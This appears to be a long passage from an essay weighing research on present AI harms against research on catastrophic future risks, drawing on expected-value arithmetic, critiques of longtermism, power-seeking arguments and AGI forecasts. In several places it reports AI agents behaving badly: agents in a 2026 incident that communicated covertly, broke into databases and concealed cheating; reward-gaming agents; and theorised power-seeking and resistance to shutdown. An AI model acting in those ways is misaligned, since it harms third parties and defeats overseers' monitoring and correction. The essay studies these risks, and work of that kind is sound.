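Good evidence about present harms is also scarcer than this argument suggests. Crawford and Calo complained in 2016 that hospitals and courts were already using AI although researchers had no agreed methods for assessing its sustained effects on people. They proposed "social-systems analysis", which considers a system's effects on everyone involved, from its conception to its regulation. One of their examples was the "heat maps" that Chicago used to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study had found that the maps made police more likely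 to target certain people but did not reduce crime. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to examine the history of the police data behind the maps, consult the affected neighbourhoods, and ask whether the police used similar techniques to find officers likely to commit misconduct.

So Hanna and Bender argue for starting with present harms because the evidence is strong, while Crawford and Calo do so because it is weak. Both can be right, because people can know that a harm exists without knowing how common it is or what causes it. But weak evidence is often the better reason for more research. If everyone already agrees that an employer withheld wages, for example, a labour inspector would help the workers more than another study would.

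A harm can be proven to exist without being the most important one to study. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines* that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They compare this to an emergency room, where doctors test many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse than running many unnecessary tests. Both men have held senior posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

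Price and Connelly suggest commercial aviation, with about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on how improbable is improbable enough. That figure is hard to apply because it is unclear what would count as one "flight" of AI. The emergency room is a better comparison. A doctor with two patients does not always treat the one with the clearer diagnosis first. Likewise, the argument from evidence supports the ordering version of the present-first view only when the harms are of roughly similar size.

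### Have the preconditions for catastrophe appeared?

Defending the exclusive version on grounds of evidence would require showing that the case for catastrophic risk is too weak to be worth studying. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 30 November 2025) comes close to making this argument. It examines a chain of reasoning that the mathematician I. J. Good began in 1965 and Bostrom developed, in which a machine improves its own design, each improvement makes the next one easier, and the machine becomes far more intelligent than people while pursuing goals that prove lethal to them. El Louadi found that none of the necessary phenomena had appeared: no sustained self-improvement, no independent strategic awareness and no lethal misalignment that resisted correction. El Louadi concluded that governments should focus on job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power.

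Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. A chart by El Louadi shows AI improving smoothly from 2012 to 2025, with no sudden acceleration. But the line is based on estimates of how fast the computing power used in training grew, not on measured results. El Louadi put those estimates through a formula that assumes a model's error falls predictably as computing power increases. The chart therefore could not show models improving in other ways, such as by redesigning themselves.

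A second chart shows that annual gains on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending grew severalfold. El Louadi takes this as a sign of diminishing returns. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

El Louadi also lists "300M+ jobs at risk" as an observable harm, but this is a forecast of jobs AI might affect, not a count of jobs lost. The comparison between "observable" and "speculative" risks therefore includes forecasts on both sides.

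Incidents in 2026 bear directly on the paper's central premise. In one, involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI agents communicated covertly through message boards, broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating. Breakthrough Journal attributes this to habits rewarded in training, and stresses that OpenAI had deliberately disabled its standard safeguards. Even if that explanation is right, the agents did hide what they were doing, so it is no longer safe to assume that "strategic misalignment", one of three things El Louadi said had persistently failed to appear, is still absent. El Louadi may still be right about the other two, because the agents did not redesign themselves and nobody has shown that their behaviour is impossible to correct.

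### Research on existing systems can be corrected

Researchers who study a system in use can find out that they were wrong, but no such check exists for a theory about a machine that nobody has built. Crawford and Calo describe a model that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most cases but recommended sending home patients with asthma, who were at high risk. The hospital automatically sent such patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further care, and the model wrongly learned that they were at low risk. Anyone who knew how the hospital worked could trace the mistake.

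Raji and Dobbe (2024) applied this idea to AI safety in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They took three problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 list that helped shape the field's technical research, and looked for real cases of each.

The first problem was "safe exploration", or how a system can learn by trial and error without doing damage. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car on a test drive killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software had failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers already had a way to review operators' behaviour, but American transport-safety investigators found that they rarely used it. The investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture", whereas an engineer might have concluded that the car needed a better plan for an inattentive operator.

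Raji and Dobbe found a similar gap in a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016. The driver could have overridden Autopilot, but relied on it too heavily and did not react in time. A laboratory test would have shown that the override worked.

They used IBM's Watson to illustrate "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising a system when it is too expensive to check its results often. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version meant to advise doctors. Privacy laws prevented the use of patient records, so Watson relied on official guidelines and journal articles. When American regulators approved a promising cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer. Four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The centre ended the project before any doctor trusted the tool enough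 to use it on patients.

Raji and Dobbe looked at the supply chain when they considered the third problem, harmful side effects. The 2016 list concerned the side effects of a running system, but labelling graphic images can harm workers before the system exists.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should develop and test their ideas about safety against real cases. They picked their examples to fit the problems, so their work cannot show how often organisations, rather than software, are at fault. It does show that a safety device can work as designed and still fail to protect anyone.

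This kind of learning works only if people survive the failure. Price and Connelly point out that novel risks do not allow for trial and error. Dafoe and Russell wrote in MIT Technology Review that advanced AI is dangerous partly because deploying it could be irreversible. Some present harms also give poor feedback. For example, AI's effect on youth hiring is still disputed.

But Price and Connelly's main example fits Raji and Dobbe's advice quite well. In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* exploded after cold weather caused its rubber-like seals to fail, killing seven people. The engineers who had designed the seals had warned of this six months earlier, and on the day before the launch they used their data to argue for a delay. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. The engineers had used evidence about an existing part to predict a disaster, as the method version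 recommends. That version lets researchers study catastrophes, provided they can say which observations they are starting from.

### People already harmed have claims on us

Present harms have victims who can ask for help now, such as a worker whose employer withheld last month's wages. Someone who might die in an AI catastrophe in 2040 has not yet been harmed. In *No need to wait for the future*, published by the Oxford Internet Institute, the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt and the lawyer Sandra Wachter write that focusing on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to the people and the planet that AI affects today. This becomes an argument about research only if we assume that an actual injury gives someone a stronger claim than a possible one, and that research is part of what we owe the injured.

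The first assumption is most convincing when the people who owe help also contributed to the injury. A developer that profits from badly paid labelling owes the labellers something that it does not owe everyone. *AI's existential crisis* (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2026) makes a similar but broader argument that the public funds and fuels AI, and should insist on more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn of their own technology's dangers.

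The second assumption often fails. Someone who is owed wages needs the money, and perhaps a lawyer. Research helps that person when they lack information they need to get paid, for instance when a confidentiality clause hides which client ordered the work. It can also help many workers at once by showing that they have the same complaint.

The contrast between today's victims and tomorrow's does not hold if a catastrophe could come soon. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, *Prospect* reported in 2026. Most of those killed would be people who are alive today, including the data workers. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and *Prospect*'s article criticises the media's readiness to defer to people in the industry. But even a much lower probability would give today's data workers a stake in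 research on loss of control as well as in research on their pay.

The claims of existing victims therefore justify reserving some research for them. They may also justify the ordering version for a company or laboratory that helped cause their injuries. They justify the exclusive version only if advanced AI poses no serious danger to anyone alive today.

### Known companies can be held to account

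Tobias Osborne, a theoretical physicist at Leibniz University Hannover, puts more weight on the companies responsible. In a January 2026 essay reported by Business Insider, Osborne accused the industry of doing "real harm right now". The examples included low-paid data labelling, the copying of artists' and writers' work without consent, environmental damage from data centres, and large amounts of AI-generated text that make trustworthy information harder to find. Osborne wants governments to apply existing laws on product liability and duty of care, which can make a company pay for a defective product or for failing to take reasonable care. Osborne says AI companies get treated like "national-security actors rather than product vendors" because they present themselves as guardians against catastrophe.

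Research can provide evidence that helps people use such laws. Crawford and Calo noted that wealthy investors had a right to understand the decisions that people and algorithms made on their behalf, while poor people who were refused a loan often never learned why. If a researcher finds out why, the applicant can take that finding to a regulator or a court. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, calls this kind of effort "the hard work of governing the technology in front of us" and fears that people would give up on it if rules were built around a future fantasy.

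But it can be hard to decide which company is responsible even for a present harm, as with the clinic's chatbot. Liability also works badly when the possible damage is enormous, because a court usually acts after the injury and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. A firm that could cause $1 trillion of damage but has only $50 billion has little financial reason to worry about the other $950 billion. Someone has to set rules for that sort of danger in advance, and that requires research on it.

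The accountability argument also applies to some incidents that safety researchers study as warnings of worse to come. In the Hugging Face case, a known company decided to disable its usual safeguards. A lawyer could ask whether it took reasonable care, just as they could ask whether a company had permission to copy a novel. Accountability is a good reason for people who design laws to start with existing companies and products, but it gives them no reason to put copyright ahead of agents that break into databases. It is also little help in deciding what a computer scientist should study.

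Osborne also argues for setting superintelligence aside because runaway machine intelligence would run into physical limits such as energy consumption. Those limits are real, but they would remove the danger only if they kept machine intelligence below a dangerous level. The human brain runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb, and IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* asks what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms it.

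### Nobody can study a system that does not exist

Andrew Ng's comparison with Mars comes closest to ruling out research on advanced AI, at least for now. Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* quotes Ng as saying that overpopulation on Mars might be a serious problem hundreds of years from now, once people have colonised the planet, and that they would have to deal with it then. Ng's own written version, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, adds that AI was still very limited, and that almost all of its economic and social value came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled with the right answer.

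Ng relied on two premises, that the danger is very distant and that people cannot do useful work on it until the technology exists. Neither implies that advanced AI will be safe. Ng was recommending that researchers postpone the problem, which is a strong form of the ordering version. Until the technology arrives, researchers would do the same work under this view as under the exclusive version.

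The IEEE Spectrum article replies that even a long-term risk can be cause for immediate concern. People can also describe a problem long before they can build the machine that would pose it. Dafoe and Russell credit the mathematician Norbert Wiener with clearly stating, in 1960, the danger of machines more intelligent than the people who set their objectives. They wrote in 2016 that nobody had solved the problem. Someone who agrees with Ng could take those 56 years as proof that early work achieves little, but the problem would also have remained unsolved if researchers had neglected it.

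*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) challenges the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction over timing. It argues that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that the pandemic and the war in Ukraine plainly were urgent. If the signatories believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies among them should have shut down their data centres at once. This is a reasonable challenge to an executive who warns of extinction and keeps building, but it doesn't apply to anyone who expected the danger later and thought a remedy would take just as long to develop.

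Ng's factual premise is also out of date. Agents that carry out long tasks, use tools and conceal what they have done now exist, and researchers can experiment on them. A narrower doubt is that findings about today's agents may not hold for much more capable ones. That is a reason to follow the method version carefully and to say how widely each finding is likely to apply.

### Preparing for disasters without predicting superintelligence

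In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. Resilience is a society's ability to absorb a shock and recover from it, whatever the cause, so a society can build it without knowing what future AI will be like. For instance, a hospital with paper records and trained staff can keep treating patients whether its computers fail because of a criminal, a faulty update or an AI agent.

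In 2026 they concede to people who worry about catastrophe that governments invest far too little against catastrophic and systemic risks, and say this would be true even if nobody had ever thought of superintelligence. Pandemics are their main example. In 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries only $1 to $2 per person a year. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations that at least 11 high-level panels have made since the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

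Narayanan and Kapoor think the situation in cybersecurity is worse, because specialists there have no tradition of modelling catastrophes. They think it is worth studying whether swarms of AI agents could take over the entire internet, a possibility raised by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They also worry about slow damage, such as news organisations losing readers who get their answers from chatbots instead. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explicitly extends resilience to such diffuse risks.

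They disagree with many safety researchers about longtermism and superintelligence. They think AI amplifies dangers that society already faces, and that it is a mistake to treat all of these as problems to be solved by aligning models. Better disease surveillance, for example, would help against a pathogen no matter which AI model, if any, someone used to make it. They also argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make matters much worse.

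Breakthrough Journal similarly argues that extinction is the wrong standard. It cites a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, which ruled out nuclear war as a route to extinction because there are too few usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people. Researchers who cared only about extinction might stop studying nuclear war, and those who cared only about present harms would never take it up.

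AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of the assumptions behind Narayanan and Kapoor's position, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are strict limits on how fast AI can progress, and that people can keep AI systems under control without aligning them. Resilience partly depends on these assumptions. Paper records help a hospital recover from one attack, but they help much less if an AI system attacks the hospital, its suppliers and the power grid at once and adapts faster than people can repair the damage.

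Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as a median outcome and have not tried to assign it probabilities. A median forecast can be correct even if there is a substantial chance of something much worse. So they could be right about the most likely course of AI and still have reason to support some research on cases where resilience would fail.

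## Why give severe future risks priority?

The argument for giving severe future risks priority begins with their scale. Even a small chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone might matter more than a harm that is certain to happen. No one would be left to recover or learn from the mistake. And if a remedy takes decades to develop, researchers may have to start before the danger is apparent.

Irreversibility and long lead times strengthen the case for prioritizing severe future risks, but they aren't sufficient on their own. Losing one beetle species is also irreversible, and many minor problems take decades to solve. Proponents usually compare a possible catastrophe with a present harm by expected value, multiplying how bad each outcome would be by how likely it is.

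People who give severe future risks priority disagree about whom to count. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, contrasts minimising expected deaths from catastrophes with protecting humanity's long-term potential. Someone who cares only about people alive now can adopt the first goal. The second, longtermist goal matters most to people who think future generations count too.

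### A worked example

Suppose there is a 5% chance that advanced AI will kall all 8 billion people now alive, and a research project would cut that chance by one part in a thousand, from 5% to 4.995%. The expected death toll is 5% of 8 billion, or 400 million, so the project saves 400,000 lives in expectation. If the chance were only 0.01% and the project would cut it by one part in a million, the expected toll would be 800,000 and the project would save 0.8 of a life in expectation.

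Whether either project is worthwhile depends on what else the money could do. The benchmark in *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000. The last column below shows how much a project could cost before bednets would save more lives for the same money.

| Chance of catastrophe | Share of it the project removes | Lives saved in expectation | Highest cost at which it matches bednets |
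|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | One part in a thousand | 400,000 | $1.6 billion |
| 5% | One part in a million | 400 | $1.6 million |
| 0.01% | One part in a thousand | 800 | $3.2 million |
| 0.01% | One part in a million | 0.8 | $3,200 |

The best case is 500,000 times better than the worst, although the catastrophe is equally large in both. The difference comes from how likely the catastrophe is and how much of the danger the work would remove (its tractability). Two people can therefore agree on how bad extinction would be and still disagree about whether to fund the project. These figures exclude people who are not yet born.

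### Counting only people alive now

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley give the most detailed version of the case that leaves out future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and take most of their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* helped popularise longtermism. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the risk of full-scale nuclear war at about 5%. He got the AI figure by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI within the century by a 20% chance that it would end in catastrophe.

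Together these estimates imply a risk of about 17% over the century. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then ask whether the American government should spend $400 billion to reduce the danger. They assume the money would lower the risk over the decade by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. American agencies routinely put a monetary value on saving a life when they assess safety rules. At $7 million a life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit would arrive later than the costs, they discount it by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About $517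 billion of that would go to Americans already alive in 2025, so the benefit to them alone would exceed the programme's cost.

The result depends on how much the programme would lower the risk. If it lowered the risk by 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.1, its benefit would be $323 billion and it would fail the test. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but they use a thought experiment to support the 0.1 figure. They imagine a thousand worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. This is a judgement, as no study has measured the effect.

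Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. At most $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance, so we can infer little about AI research by itself from the overall result. On the same figures, though, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000. If Ord is right about AI, this means reducing the decade's AI risk by roughly one part in 700. If the risk is a hundred times smaller, the same money would have to reduce it by about a seventh, which would be much harder for a research programme to achieve.

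### Counting future generations

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would cause 7.92 billion deaths, and the second would add 80 million to that. Counting only deaths, the difference between peace and the first war is much bigger than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second would end human history.

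In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom estimated the value of reducing extinction risk. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living a hundred years, there will be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. Bostrom concluded that, as a rule of thumb, anyone who wants to help humanity as a whole should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

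The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts equally whether or not the person already exists. Many people reject the second assumption. They think it is good to make people happy but see no comparable reason to create happy people, so in their view it wrongs nobody if future generations never exist.

Greaves and MacAskill answer this in part by looking for what they call persistent states, conditions that would last for an extremely long time once the world entered them. The effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict, but making a good persistent state more likely could matter for as long as the state lasts. Extinction is one such state. Another is a world that a superintelligent AI controls permanently, either in pursuit of its own goals or on behalf of a dictator. Such a world could have a huge population leading bad lives, and preventing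 that would help people who are going to exist anyway.

They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending could avert at least 1% of AI catastrophes, and they deliberately assume only a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century. The spending would then lower the risk by 1 in 100,000. With 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, their most cautious estimate of the future population, this would save a billion lives in expectation, at a dollar each. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, it would save at most 80,000, at $12,500 each, and bednets would do about three times as much good. On these figures, the case for AI safety depends on future generations. On Ord's estimate of 10%, it does not, because the same spending would save up to 8 million people alive now, at $125 each.

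Shulman and Thornley worry that if the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, as longtermists argue, a government should accept almost any sacrifice by people alive now for a tiny reduction in risk. It might, for example, cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies. Voters would never accept this, so Shulman and Thornley recommend that longtermists ask governments only for what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. Even committed longtermists may not want to claim that such extreme sacrifices are justified. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney find that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, and they leave open whether a more expansive form is plausible.

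### Thorstad's objections to the arithmetic

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count equally, but disputes the calculations. His first objection, in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, is that extinction is a danger in every century, not just this one. Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> people will exist only if humanity survives 10 million centuries. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to bring the risk below about two in a million per century and keep it there. Ord puts this century's risk at about one in six. The reduction that looks tiny in Bostrom's calculation is therefore enormous, and achieving it depends mostly on people who are not yet born.

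The second objection is that later dangers reduce the value of surviving this one. Suppose each century of human history has the same value, *v*, and the same chance, *r*, of ending in extinction. Humanity can then expect to survive another (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries, which is four if the risk is 20% and 99 if it is 1%. Surviving the present century is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the later ones, which comes to *v*/*r*. A project that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so its value is *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, or *f* × *v*.

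Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of one century of human life, however high the risk is. And if AI is only one of several dangers, a higher total risk makes work on AI less valuable, because something else is more likely to destroy the future that the work protects. Longtermists who stress how dangerous the world is may therefore be weakening their own case. They can answer this by arguing that the risk is unusually high now and will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. They may be right, but that is a bold prediction and needs its own evidence.

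Third, Thorstad objects to estimating future population by multiplying the number of people Earth could support by the time it stays habitable. Birth rates are falling, and the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if they settle at about 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. If 30 billion people are still to be born, Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion would save 300,000 lives at about $3,300 each, which is hardly better than bednets.

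These objections greatly weaken the longtermist case, but they don't make future people negligible. If the worked example has a 5% risk from AI as part of a total risk of 20% in this and every later century, and 10 billion lives per century, cutting the AI risk by one part in a thousand would save 2.5 million lives in expectation. That is 2,000 times smaller than the 5 billion expected from the same cut if 10<sup>14</sup> lives were at stake. But it is still about six times the 400,000 lives that the project would save among people alive now.

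The three objections don't affect the 400,000 figure, because it doesn't depend on the future being long or populous. A critic of the figure has to argue that the catastrophe is unlikely or that research would not prevent it.

### How small a chance deserves attention?

Price and Connelly argued that the more harm a catastrophe could do, the less likely it must be before researchers can ignore it. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, uses the same principle to assign the burden of proof. A criminal court puts that burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Wrongly dismissing a danger to all of humanity would be worse still, so Price places the burden on those who want to dismiss it.

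Price keeps the rough ceiling of 1 in 10 million, borrowed from aviation. NASA's managers set a much looser target for the risk of losing a Space Shuttle, 1 in 100,000, and engineers who spoke to the physicist Richard Feynman thought the real figure was about 1 in 100. If people at NASA could disagree by a factor of a thousand about a machine their own organisation had built, nobody should be very confident that the risk from AI is below 1 in 10 million.

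The threshold is a good reason to study a danger, but it does not show that the danger should come first. A 1 in 10 million chance of 8 billion deaths is 800 expected deaths, about as many as occur on American roads in a week. A risk at that level could deserve some researchers and still rank far below road safety. Price asks for no more than this, and recommends a community that works on both short-term and long-term risks. Putting future catastrophe first requires showing that its probability is far above the threshold and that research can lower it.

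### Would advanced AI seek power?

One of the two main arguments for a high probability is that AI might seek power, and the other is that it might rapidly improve itself. The first argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means are useful for almost any end. A machine that makes paperclips and one that looks for a cancer cure would both do better with more money and computers, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents will probably seek resources and protect themselves, whatever their final goals.

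Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds a gap in this argument. An agent may not pursue power even if power would be useful to it, and an agent that does pursue power may not seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes but would not rob a bank, even if escape were certain, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that AI systems will care so little about such things that they would accept humanity's ruin to gain power.

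Defenders of the argument point to systems that learned the wrong goal. One agent, rewarded when it saw fewer dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that language models understand much better what people want. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

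This test is weak evidence, because a model that recognises a terrible plan when asked about it might still follow one during a long task that rewards success. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face case were far more advanced than GPT-4o, and they broke into databases and covered up their cheating. But they did not try to take over the world, so Thorstad could still be right that ordinary misbehaviour is far from catastrophic ambition.

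Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would seek power. The best-known theorems, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), rest on counting the preferences an agent could have. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down or enter a room and choose between two activities there. It could rank these three outcomes in six orders. Shutdown comes first in two of them, and one of the activities comes first in the other four, so if every order is equally likely, the agent will probably prefer to stay on. Turner and colleagues proved the much more general result that, for most ways of assigning rewards, an agent does better by keeping its options open.

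Thorstad thinks we can learn little from this about how real agents will behave. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of many harmless states, such as counting different kinds of sheep, which the agent can never leave. With ten kinds of sheep and two activities in the room, counting some kind of sheep ranks first in ten twelfths of the possible preference orders. If the share of orders predicts behaviour, designers could make a dangerous agent safe by adding enough harmless states to Dreamland. If it does not, the theorem gives us no reason to expect an agent to resist being switched off.

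Thorstad argues that counting possible goals cannot show that an AI system is likely to be dangerous, because agents do not get their goals at random. There are many more ways to harm an old woman at a crossing than to help her, but most passers-by are not dangerous because their upbringing gave them decent values, and training might do the same for an AI system. This objection succeeds against the theorems, but the question then becomes how reliably training instils the values that developers intend, and no theorem about possible rewards can settle that.

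Thorstad shows that the leading arguments do not establish that AI will seek catastrophic power, but it doesn't follow that the chance is negligible. Someone who put the risk at 5% because of these arguments might reasonably lower it to 0.5%, and the project in the worked example would then save 40,000 lives in expectation instead of 400,000. Some routes to catastrophe also don't require AI to seek power. A dictator could use obedient AI to make a regime permanent, and a society could weaken gradually through harms that nobody intended.

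Thorstad and Price also disagree about the burden of proof. Thorstad wants evidence as strong as the concern that governments now show, while Price wants very strong evidence before anyone dismisses the danger. Price's own reasoning suggests a compromise, since the burden of proof should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Weak evidence can therefore justify a research grant without justifying a worldwide halt to AI development. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, the grant will have wasted some money and a few careers, while a halt would have done far more harm, including any delay to medical treatments.

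### Acting on probabilities nobody can measure

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so we can't calculate how often they occur. Bostrom argues that an unknown probability need not be small. If you can't tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, you should treat it as unsafe. There is also reason to doubt very low estimates. If a study puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the study contains a serious mistake is probably much higher, and most of the real risk may come from the possibility that the study is wrong.

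If a tiny probability of an enormous loss can always justify action, anyone can win an argument by describing a big enough loss. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger promises the victim an astronomical reward for handing over a wallet. However unlikely the mugger is to keep the promise, a large enough reward makes the expected value of paying positive. Price accepts that this worry is reasonable in general, but says it does not apply to AI because the probabilities people give are far from tiny.

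But those probabilities are mostly personal judgements. In a 2022 survey, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Shulman and Thornley cite this survey but note that researchers' answers to an earlier one changed implausibly with small changes in the wording of the questions. The figures are good evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously, but they give little reason to think the risk is 5% rather than 0.5%.

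Even if the danger is 5%, any one project is very unlikely to prevent it. The best project in the worked example has a 1 in 20,000 chance of doing so. Governments often act on odds like this, and cost-benefit studies commonly measure what people would pay to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000. But a car safety rule applies to millions of drivers, and statisticians can later check whether deaths fell. There is no similar way to check whether a particular project prevented the end of the world.

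A project might also make things worse. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. They might have tried to spread Christianity by force, and would probably never have thought of supporting science. Greaves and MacAskill still think it too pessimistic to say that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. But even a smaller chance of backfiring can greatly reduce the expected benefit. If the best project in the example has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by one part in a thousand and a 40% chance of raising it by as much, its expected benefit falls from 400,000 lives to 80,000.

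This uncertainty favors research over most other spending on future risks. A study that shows which safety methods fail can redirect much larger sums later, even if it prevents no harm itself. Greaves and MacAskill make this point about research into how to help the far future, and suggest that society could also save money until it knows more. Saving makes sense only if enough time remains to use what people learn.

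### If advanced AI arrives within a research career

There may not be much time to prepare. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. According to Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg said on 25 November that "Minimal AGI" had a better than even chance of arriving before 2028. Two days later the researcher Ege Erdil gave a more cautious forecast in a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

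*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives even later dates. In April and May, the institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. Its demanding definition of AGI required a commercial system to outperform 90% of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

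| Forecaster | What they are predicting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 (provisional) |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Superforecasters | AGI as the institute defines it | Median of 2047, if it comes this century |
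| Experts | AGI as the institute defines it | Median of 2050, if it comes this century |

Some of this spread comes from the different definitions, since a "minimal" AGI could exist for years before AI outperformed most professionals in every office job. The experts were also much less certain than their median alone suggests. They gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance that it would come by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance by 2039, so even these cautious forecasters did not rule out advanced AI within 13 years.

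The panel may be underestimating how fast AI will progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026, as Live Science reported. In the panel's 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI system would be 80% reliable on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

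However, success in mathematics and programming does not guarantee success in every office job. Hassabis and Legg have seen unreleased systems, but they also work for a company that benefits when people expect rapid progress. Forecasts can also move in both directions. FutureSearch notes that the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland pushed their AGI dates back during 2025, then brought them forward in early 2026.

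A doctoral student who is 25 in 2026 will be 49 in 2050. If AGI arrives by then, the danger we now call long-term will fall within that student's career, and most of the people it could harm are already alive. Someone who doesn't care about distant generations, or who accepts all of Thorstad's objections to longtermist calculations, can still think research on this danger is urgent.

Short timelines also change which research is useful. A theory that needs twenty years of work will come too late if dangerous systems arrive in three, while tests of existing models or emergency plans might be ready in time. If AGI is more likely to arrive around 2050, slower and more fundamental research might be finished in time to help. A funder who is unsure of the date has reason to support some of each.

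But an early date for AGI is not evidence that AGI will be dangerous, and Etzioni was equally wrong to treat a distant date as evidence of safety. The date also affects the value of preventing a catastrophe less than the probability does. At the 7% discount rate that Shulman and Thornley use, preventing a catastrophe in 2029 is worth about four times as much today as preventing one in 2050. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% rather than 0.01%, the same work is 500 times as valuable.

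## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

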